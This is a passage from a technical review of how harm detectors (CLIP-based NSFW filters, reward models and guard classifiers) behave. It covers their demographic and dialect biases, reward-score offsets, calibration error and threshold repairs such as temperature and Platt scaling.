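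Their counts of individual features show a similar problem. Before the correction, emoji appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers that the Skywork model preferred as in those it rejected. Afterwards the ratio was 0.6, so the correction turned a preference for emoji into a preference against them. The ratio for bold type fell from 1.25 to about 0.9. Preferred answers were only about 5% longer than rejected ones, both before and after. These counts don't come from controlled pairs, so emoji may simply be common in the overvalued chatbot's answers.

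For harm detection, the inflation matters most when comparing chatbots. If the same threshold is used for all of them, fewer harmful answers would be flagged from a chatbot with inflated scores. Pant compares differently trained versions of one model by their reward scores, which runs this risk because some of those versions had gone through preference optimisation.

### Every possible one-word answer

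One-word answers leave no room for differences in length or layout. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including symbols and scraps of code.

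The models disagreed widely, even those from the same developer. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and words for violent crimes at the bottom. Another put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. ".assertFalse" scored −11.4 and "raping" scored −10.7, so a threshold that flagged the violent word would also flag the harmless code.

Christian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with those from a public website, where volunteers had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Between a reward model and the volunteers it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The volunteers are not a representative sample, so the disagreement between models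 is the more reliable result.

Even capitalization changed the scores. One model scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a 72% chance that people would prefer "LOVE".

Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question left the scores largely in the same order, but asking for the "worst" thing did not simply reverse that order. Many tokens scored low as answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. An operator therefore can't get a harm score by asking for the worst answer and flipping the sign. The choice of question also mattered in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests.

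The scores are less informative at the low end of the scale, which matters most for harm detection. With the "greatest" question, scores in eight of the ten models rose more steeply with pleasantness among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. Agreement with the volunteers was also weaker for the 100 things they ranked lowest (a correlation of 0.08) than for the 100 they ranked highest (0.19). Most models placed the Holocaust, which the volunteers ranked last, considerably higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual instruction to raters may contribute, because it asks which answer is better, not which is worse. This weakness matters less for training chatbots, which mostly requires telling good answers from very good ones.

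Common words also scored higher than rare ones in all ten models for the "best" question, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two, five and eight models, respectively. So for the two positive questions, much of the effect arose because pleasant words are common. Christian and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the language models underlying the reward models, which learn to assign common words higher probabilities. A harmful answer in everyday language might therefore score slightly higher than the same answer in technical terms, although one-word answers are weak evidence about full sets of instructions.

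## Which people are wrongly flagged or left out?

Sexual-content detectors flag harmless photographs of women more often than harmless photographs of men. The gap is far wider for a probe trained on labelled pictures than for a similarity detector that uses the same CLIP embeddings. Many reward models give higher scores to text with gender stereotypes, but their biases about race and dialect vary between models and tests.

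A detector can wrongly flag a group's harmless content, such as a woman's holiday photograph, or miss content that harms the group, such as a racist caricature. A test on harmless pictures can reveal only the false alarms.

### False alarms about women

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three detectors on photographs they treated as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. Two of the detectors, the Stable Diffusion filter and the LAION probe, use the same unchanged version of CLIP. The third, NSFW-CNN, is a purpose-trained classifier that does not use CLIP.

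Leu and colleagues took photographs from Google Conceptual Captions, which was gathered automatically from the web, and from MSCOCO, which contains everyday scenes. They used existing labels for the perceived gender and skin tone of the people pictured and, for Google Conceptual Captions only, their age. They kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures without people. The probe flagged one, NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 131.

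The table gives the false positive rates for pictures of people.

| Detector | Women, web pictures | Men, web pictures | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION probe | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.25% | 1.24% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |

On the web pictures, the probe flagged women 28 times as often as men. Compared with the Stable Diffusion filter, it raised about three times as many false alarms about women and a sixth as many about men. The labelled data probably added most of the bias, because the two detectors start from the same embeddings and a stricter threshold would have raised the rate for men as well. If most of the training pictures labelled "porn" or "sexy" showed women, a woman's face would have helped predict those labels. Leu and colleagues did not examine those pictures, so this is an inference.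 It is consistent with the results for NSFW-CNN, which was also trained on labelled pictures and flagged women about six times as often as men.

Leu and colleagues found that most of the women in the flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. The detectors flagged few men, and many of those men had features that people associate with women. Some of the web photographs of women may have been more revealing than those of men, which would explain part of the gap.

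Leu and colleagues also made heat maps to see which parts of a picture led to a flag. For the two CLIP-based detectors, they covered random parts of each picture and recorded how the result changed. The probe relied mainly on faces, especially women's. For one picture of a woman beside a man showing much more skin, the map centred on her face.

Women's faces had less influence on the Stable Diffusion filter, which also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. The heat map for the doughnut focused on the hole, and when the filter flagged people who were eating, the map centred on the food. Leu and colleagues suspected that some of the filter's hidden concepts resembled these shapes, which fits the list of sexual terms that Rando and colleagues had recovered. The heat maps are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

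All three detectors flagged people with lighter skin more often. On the web pictures, the probe flagged 8.4% of those showing people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those showing people with darker skin, while the filter flagged 5.2% and 1.6%. This evidence is weaker than that on gender because there were about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin. NSFW-CNN's rate for darker skin comes from a single flagged picture.

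The age results differ between the two CLIP-based detectors. (The paper's text swaps them at this point, so these figures follow its table.)

| Detector | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION probe | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only nappies, so bare skin probably played a part.

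The audit has no false negative rates because Leu and colleagues had no reliable set of explicit pictures and saw ethical problems in downloading one. The probe might therefore catch more explicit pictures of women than the filter does. If it does, an operator would have to weigh that benefit against the false alarms.

False alarms also change who remains in a collection. Removing every web picture that the probe flagged would reduce the share of pictures showing women from 36% to 32%. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports that two of three classifiers flagged harmless artworks showing women significantly more often than those showing men.

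### What CLIP associates with different groups

CLIP has demographic associations before anyone trains a probe on it, so labels are not the only source of bias. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces. The options were 14 descriptions of race and gender, four non-human labels such as "gorilla", and three crime labels such as "thief".

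CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of pictures of Black people and at most 7.6% of pictures of any other group. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women. By race, crime labels were most common for White people (24.9%) and Indian people (24.4%), followed by Middle Eastern people (19.7%) and Black people (16.4%). The most affected group therefore depends on which harmful label the operator uses.

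The choice of threshold also affects how people are mislabelled. When Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress, a probability threshold of 4% mostly gave suitable labels such as "lawmaker" for both men and women. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Lowering the threshold to catch more harm may also let in such weak, stereotyped associations.

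Some associations are with individual people, which may explain why the Stable Diffusion filter blocked pictures of Donald Trump. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it until CLIP rated it a close match for a celebrity's name. They made 100 images for each name and ran the filter on them. The table gives the average number flagged.

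| Training data of the CLIP model | Five women | Four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpublished collection | 66 | 14 |
| LAION-400M | 37 | 11 |
| LAION-2B | 17 | 11 |

With OpenAI's model, the number of images flagged for individual women ranged from 9 to 94. The words closest to the name of the woman with 94 flagged images included many sexual terms. The counts may exaggerate the difference between women and men, because the filter is a CLIP-based detector that flags women somewhat more often. Kazemi and colleagues caution that associations found when CLIP is used to generate images do not necessarily affect its ordinary use.

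These associations plausibly come from web data. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched LAION-400M for captions containing "desi", a word for South Asian people and culture. In 34% of the 34,516 matches, the caption or web address also contained a term such as "porn" or "sex". The share was 28% for "Latina". The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", so it probably caught some harmless pages. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, but it also came largely from the web.

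The same search suggests that a detector can miss sexual content about a group. LAION had used CLIP to tag pictures as likely or unlikely to be explicit. Of the 11,782 "desi" pictures with a suspect term, only 164 were tagged as explicit, and 79% were tagged as unlikely to be explicit. A model can therefore learn to associate a group with pornography from pictures that CLIP-based tagging missed.

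### Whose pictures CLIP filtering leaves out

CLIP also affects who appears in training data when developers use it to remove badly captioned pictures, as LAION did. This filtering uses the same similarity score as harm detection, though it doesn't target harm. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text collections. They kept the 30% of 12.8 million pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and compared them with the full set.

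Face-analysis software estimated gender and age in a sample of about 11,000 pictures that contained one face. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Filtering was especially likely to remove pictures of older women, but among people under 20, it removed boys more often than girls.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English text. When Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their CLIP embeddings, pictures in the Asian group passed least often and those in the Black group most often, so the results for race don't follow a simple pattern of majority and minority.

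The software can misjudge gender and age, and captions may differ in quality between websites about different groups. Hong and colleagues therefore don't claim that CLIP excludes a picture because of who is in it. The effect on the collection is the same whatever the cause, and developers use such collections to train new CLIP models.

### Image-preference scorers

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest, while CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last.

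VQAScore, another model that rates how well a picture fits a text, scored pictures of White people higher than pictures of Black people on positive descriptions and lower on negative ones. Operators of harm detectors usually store a negative description, so a detector that flagged close matches to it would raise more false alarms about Black people.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also adjusted the starting noise of image generators to raise each scorer's score. With PickScore, the share of pictures that a separate classifier labelled sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. That classifier could be biased against women, but they also measured the share of exposed skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. An operator who treated a high PickScore as a sign of safety could therefore favour sexualised pictures of women.

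### Stereotypes in reward models

For text, Ghazaryan and Dönmez used StereoSet, which gives short contexts that can continue with either a stereotype or its opposite. If a reward model scores the stereotype higher, a threshold is less likely to flag it, so this test is relevant to missed harm. The table shows how often Skywork-8B preferred the continuation that went against the stereotype, calculated from their reported log-odds.

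| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the opposite of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks almost neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. All five closely studied models preferred gender stereotypes. In a larger group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, seven leaned in each direction. These results are consistent with the models' relatively weak accuracy on discriminatory answers.

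WinoGender comes closer to a test for false alarms, because its paired sentences differ only in whether a pronoun is male, female or neutral. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of 240 pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. If such score differences carried over to a detector with a fixed threshold, the detector would flag some sentences about one gender and pass otherwise identical sentences about the other.

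ArmoRM-8B scored the female version higher 51% of the time on WinoGender, which is almost even, but it scored the gender stereotype higher in about two thirds of the StereoSet pairs. A developer who ran only WinoGender would have concluded that the model had no gender bias.

A reward model's rank on a general benchmark does not reliably predict its social biases. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09). Models with higher scores did avoid racial and religious stereotypes more often (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but this mostly reflected differences between families of underlying language models, and the relationship disappeared within a family.

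Naming a group can also lower a score. Among the roughly 7,500 items that Christian and colleagues compared, the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught the models to avoid identity terms altogether. The models were scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and an identity term is an odd answer to that question, but a detector with this tendency could still flag harmless text because it mentions a group.

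### Dialect

According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), researchers in 2019 found that older toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. Later work traced part of the problem to the people who labelled the data. Labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on such labels could therefore wrongly flag what Black people write and miss abuse against them.

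The evidence on reward models is more mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench items into African American English and tested 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the translated items, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals.

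The translation may explain part of this, since speakers of African American English had rated the naturalness of one set of translation rules at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, nine models scored the African American English version higher, six scored it lower and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty, which could have distorted the scores.

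Individual cases show both kinds of error. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model gave the higher score to a refusal in standard English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN in the translated version. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model gave the higher score to a sympathetic reply, but to a flat refusal when the replies were in African American English.

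*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that the direction of bias can change within reward models too. The models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English, but they sometimes penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems, depending on the model and the task. A correction that added a fixed bonus for dialect would therefore make some errors worse.

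Similarity detectors for text may be less sensitive to dialect. With one embedding model, Yang measured an average similarity of 0.92 between tweets in African American English and their standard English versions, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. A harmful prompt rewritten in dialect would therefore usually stay near its stored example, though a score close to the threshold could cross it. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that dialect can also get harmful prompts past safety checks on image generators, much as translation into less common languages does with chatbots.

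### Remedies

Adding a suitable harmless label can reduce CLIP's wrongful flags. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to their list, the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, the share barely changed (13.9% to 13.4%), so each affected group may need its own label. This remedy doesn't work for the Stable Diffusion filter as it stands, because the filter doesn't weigh its stored concepts against harmless alternatives.

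Developers can improve the labelling instructions for detectors that learn from labels. The 2019 tweet research found that people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect. Labels collected this way would reduce false alarms only if the developer then trained the detector on them. Leu and colleagues call for more balanced data but did not test whether retraining the LAION probe on such data would close its gender gap.

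Making a reward model avoid stereotypes can weaken its preference for relevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most among the five models, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. The other four preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. Across the 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to have a weaker preference for relevant text.

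Changing the prompt is easier than retraining, but the effect is hard to predict. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns fell from 73% to 61%. On StereoSet, a similar instruction made InternLM2-7B worse, reducing the share of pairs in which it preferred the opposite of the stereotype from 59% to 45%.

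## Does the same score mean the same thing everywhere?

The same score usually means different things in different settings. A score of 0.8 can correspond to very different chances of harm depending on the model, the list of labels, the prompt and how common harm is, even when the detector ranks items in roughly the right order from least to most harmful. An operator who copies a threshold from one setting to another assumes that the score means the same thing in both.

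### Ranking and calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A detector that gave every harmful item 0.02 and every harmless item 0.01 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. If 30% of the items in a collection were harmful, a detector that gave every item 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell harmful items from harmless ones.

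The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts items into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with the share of its items that are harmful, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar p_m - f_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ items fall in group $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average score and $f_m$ the share that are harmful. Suppose a detector gives 60 of 100 items a score of 0.9, and 42 of them (70%) are harmful. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.2, and 6 of them (15%) are harmful. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

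Many studies instead apply the formula to a detector's confidence in its verdict, so a harm score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". They then compare this confidence with the share of verdicts that are correct. This version doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

Errors can also cancel out within a group. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecast looks right on average but is wrong for both kinds. A harm score can fail in the same way if it is too high for medical questions and too low for disguised attacks.

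### CLIP's probabilities depend on the list of labels

A cosine similarity of 0.26 doesn't mean a 26% chance of harm. To get something that looks like a probability, CLIP users compare an image with several labels at once. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which $s_k$ is the image's similarity to label $k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}.$$

CLIP learned the scale factor of 100 during training. If an image has a similarity of 0.26 to "unsafe" and 0.24 to "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is $e^{26}/(e^{26}+e^{24})$ = 0.88. If the operator adds a third label, "a medical photograph", and the image has a similarity of 0.27 to it, the probability of "unsafe" falls to 0.26, even though the image's similarity to "unsafe" hasn't changed.

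Extra labels can also raise the total score for harm. If the third label were "violent", with a similarity of 0.26, "unsafe" and "violent" would each get 0.47. Describing the same harm twice would raise the total from 0.88 to 0.94. The score also depends on the scale factor. With a factor of 50, the original two similarities would give 0.73 instead of 0.88.

These probabilities indicate which label on the list fits best. They can be well calibrated when one of the labels is always right, but many of the images a safety filter processes fit none of its labels.

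SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately, so adding a label doesn't change the other scores. Scoring pairs separately doesn't make the scores probabilities of harm, though. *Language as a Label* (2025), which used image-text models to recognise everyday postures, found that adjusting one scale factor brought the confidence of CLIP-style models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP.

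### Thresholds belong to one encoder

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. Researchers call this the modality gap, and *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

Suppose embeddings had three numbers, and the first depended only on whether the item was a photograph or a text. A photograph of a dog is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the caption "a dog" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and a photograph of a cat at (0.6, 0, 0.8). All three have length 1. The dog photograph's similarity to its own caption is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, but its similarity to the cat photograph is 0.36. If an operator replaced a stored word with stored example photographs and kept a threshold of 0.25, the filter in this example would flag every photograph.

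Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), the group that first described it in 2022 suggested that the two networks' random initial weights place their outputs in separate narrow cones, and that training keeps them apart. Others have blamed mismatched pairs, insufficient training or captions that leave out much of what a picture shows. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

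Newer models still have the gap. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found nearly the same difference between image-text and image-image similarities in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, although SigLIP 2 also trains on comparisons between images. Two groups that tried closing the gap after training reported that this can make the model worse at its tasks.

Similarities between two texts vary just as much from one encoder to another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six text encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table shows the results for three of them at a threshold of 0.8. For comparison, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

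| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that people also rated 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.81 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 0.86 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| gte-base | 0.85 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoder with the strictest threshold in practice was slightly worse at ranking than the other two. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.7 or more with three of the six encoders, but about 0.2 with two others. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) also found that the same score can mean different things with different encoders, using 18,785 pairs of idioms from different languages. Two encoders ranked the pairs in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.78), but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs with each.

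Neither test involved harmful content, but a similarity detector applies the same kind of threshold. A developer who replaces the CLIP model in the Stable Diffusion filter therefore has to set all the filter's stored thresholds again, even if the new model is better.

### Reward scores have no common zero

As explained earlier, Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If every answer to prompt $x$ gets an extra amount $c(x)$, that amount cancels out:

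$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The training loss therefore stays the same, and preference data alone can't determine $c(x)$.

The offset can determine whether any threshold works for a detector. The table shows invented scores for a safe and a harmful answer to each of two prompts.

| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | −1 |
| Prompt B | 1 | −2 |
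| Prompt A with 4 added | 6 | 3 |

With the original scores, a threshold of 0 separates safe from harmful answers. After the addition, the harmful answer to prompt A scores 3 and the safe answer to prompt B scores 1, so any threshold that flags the harmful answer also flags the safe one. On each prompt, the safe answer still scores 3 points higher than the harmful one, so the loss on each pair is still 0.049.

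Sharing one network across all prompts limits such offsets, but how much depends on the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compared poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for comparing poem scores with code scores. Chatbot preference data nearly always compare answers to the same prompt. A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF avoids the problem because its labels mark each answer as harmful or not.

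Scores from two reward models are even harder to compare because each model has its own scale. For this reason, Ghazaryan and Dönmez used score differences only within a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using a reward score to block unsafe answers.

### The effect of how common harm is

A detector's precision falls as harmful content becomes rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. On a platform with 1% harmful content, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 harmful and 495 harmless items in every 10,000, so only about 15% of flagged items are harmful. On a test set where half the items are harmful, the figure would be 95%.

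The same arithmetic applies to a calibrated score. A score of 0.9 on the balanced test set means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. On the platform, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless items each look the same in both places. The operator must also know how common harm is on the platform.

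The best choice of detector can change as well. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared language models as moderators by the cost

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful content, FA the false positive rate, Miss the share of harmful items the model misses, and $\lambda$ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With $\lambda$ = 1 and at most 5% harmful content, the cheapest model in the comparison was OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of harmless ones.

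That result depends more on how misses and false alarms are weighted than on OLMo. When 1% of content is harmful, OLMo's weighted error is 0.102, compared with 0.010 for a moderator that flags nothing. Neither OLMo nor Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate open model in the test, does better than flagging nothing until a miss counts about 20 times as much as a false alarm.

### Measured calibration

CLIP is fairly well calibrated on ordinary image categories. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.044 across ten datasets, ranging from 0.016 on everyday objects to 0.091 on satellite images. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar average of 0.050 on four harder versions of ImageNet.

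That calibration is easy to lose. The same paper tested methods that adapt CLIP to each new image. One of them, TPS, raised average accuracy from 57% to 63% but increased the ECE to 0.285. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration. None of these tests used harmful images, and the correct label was always among the options, so the results probably overstate how well CLIP would work as a harm detector.

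For reward models, researchers usually measure whether the predicted preference between two answers is calibrated. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 on part of *RM-Bench*, after fitting a curve that turns score differences into probabilities. Thies and colleagues found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy were usually better calibrated. These results concern choices between two answers, so they don't show whether a score of −2 means the same chance of harm on every prompt.

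Purpose-trained classifiers do output a probability of harm, but it is often wrong. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for prompts and 0.114 for chatbot answers. Llama Guard 3 ranged from 0.076 to 0.334 across sets of prompts. The classifiers tended to be overconfident, even when their accuracy was good. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.928 but an ECE of 0.349.

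One of their experiments showed a problem similar to the one with reward offsets. They asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a chatbot's answers but replaced every answer with a blank space. On average, it gave the blank answer a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. A blank answer can't harm anyone, so the classifier was partly scoring the prompt.

More recent tests also show large differences between datasets. Jiang and colleagues measured a smoothed version of ECE for Llama Guard 3 and found 0.051 on WildGuard's data, 0.119 on BeaverTails and 0.169 on CoSApien, a set with unusual safety policies. Their own model, which they trained partly for calibration, had errors of 0.047, 0.017 and 0.076. Liu and colleagues had measured 0.111 for Llama Guard 3 on WildGuard's test answers, about twice the 0.051 that Jiang and colleagues found. Differences in prompts and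 formulas may explain the gap, so calibration errors are best compared within one study.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a detector catches harm. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed more than half of the harmful items. Its ECE was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones.

### A calibrated judge that misses one harmful answer in nine

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Jev is a commercial model that works like a model judge but returns a probability instead of text. They used it to estimate the probability that each of 1,609 chatbot answers from WildGuardTest was harmful. Its expected calibration error (ECE) against human labels was only 0.014.

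In their set-up, Jev's verdict is final when its confidence is at least 93%, and a stronger judge checks the remaining 19.4% of answers. Jev passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%) with at least that confidence, so the stronger judge would never check them. Jev did not flag any harmless answers as harmful with that much confidence.

The low calibration error is compatible with the 30 misses. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 answers and wrong about 30 of them, so it was right about 97.7% of the time. A judge that reports 98% confidence should be wrong about once in 50 verdicts. Calibration doesn't determine which verdicts are wrong, and here all 30 errors were harmful answers that Jev had passed. Only 17% of the answers in the test were harmful, so these few errors were a large share of the harmful answers.

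Better calibration also brought little improvement in recall. When Lee and colleagues let Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard abstain on the same share of answers as Jev, they had ECEs of 0.049 and 0.056, about four times Jev's. They confidently missed 29 and 33 harmful answers, almost the same number as Jev. Llama Guard 3 and Jev missed 15 of the same answers, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. A second classifier of this kind therefore adds less protection than its own error rate suggests.

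Raising the required confidence to 99% cut confident misses to 1.9% of harmful answers, but 63% of all answers then needed the stronger judge.

Jev's calibration on WildGuardTest did not hold everywhere. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks of chatbot failures, from jailbreaks to flattery and privacy violations. The ECE was 0.047 with all the results pooled, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168. On sets this small, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.074 by chance. Jev ranked items well, with a median AUC of about 0.9, but its average probability typically missed the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. That average was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and pooling hid this, as in the rain example.

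### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, which takes the log-odds of a detector's probability $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and divides them by a number $T$ chosen to fit labelled examples. With $T$ = 3, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.79, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Hu found that the best $T$ for six general language models was between 2.7 and 9.0, so all six were overconfident. The correction reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

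Temperature scaling did not change any verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after the correction. Scaling makes a probability easier to interpret, but it does not change how items rank or which ones fall above a threshold of 0.5.

*Platt scaling* adds a shift. It turns a raw score $s$ into

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $a$ stretches the scale and $b$ moves the point at which the probability reaches one half. This suits cosine similarities, which have no natural zero for harm. When Tacheny fitted such a curve to each of the six text encoders, using 5,749 other rated pairs, their ECEs fell from between 0.042 and 0.359 to between 0.016 and 0.039. At a threshold of 0.8, between 80% and 85% of the accepted pairs were now truly similar with every encoder. Some disagreement remained, because two encoders put 8% to 15% of comparisons in opposite orders, and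 no rising curve can reverse an order.

Platt scaling is less suited to reward models. It applies the same $a$ and $b$ to every prompt, so it can correct a shift that all prompts share but not an offset $c(x)$ that varies between them.

An operator can also set a separate threshold for each category of harm. Guo and colleagues did something similar, fitting Jev's threshold on ten labelled items from each benchmark. The median F1 score rose from 0.706 to 0.793, but on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels, the new thresholds lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels can also be too few when harm is rare. If 1% of items are harmful, a random sample of ten contains no harmful item about 90% of the time.

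All these repairs depend on labelled data similar to the content the detector will see. Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small set of prompts, then applied those temperatures to other datasets, with far weaker results. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 0.161, WildGuard's fell only from 0.144 to 0.140, and that of MD-Judge, the best classifier for answers, rose from 0.114 to 0.145. Tacheny's curves stopped matching human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, though the encoders still agreed with each other.

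The most extreme case comes from outside safety. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that judges whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. Because the two figures add up to about 100%, the old threshold may have put nearly every case in the wrong class. Temperature scaling could not have helped, since it does not change verdicts at a fixed threshold.

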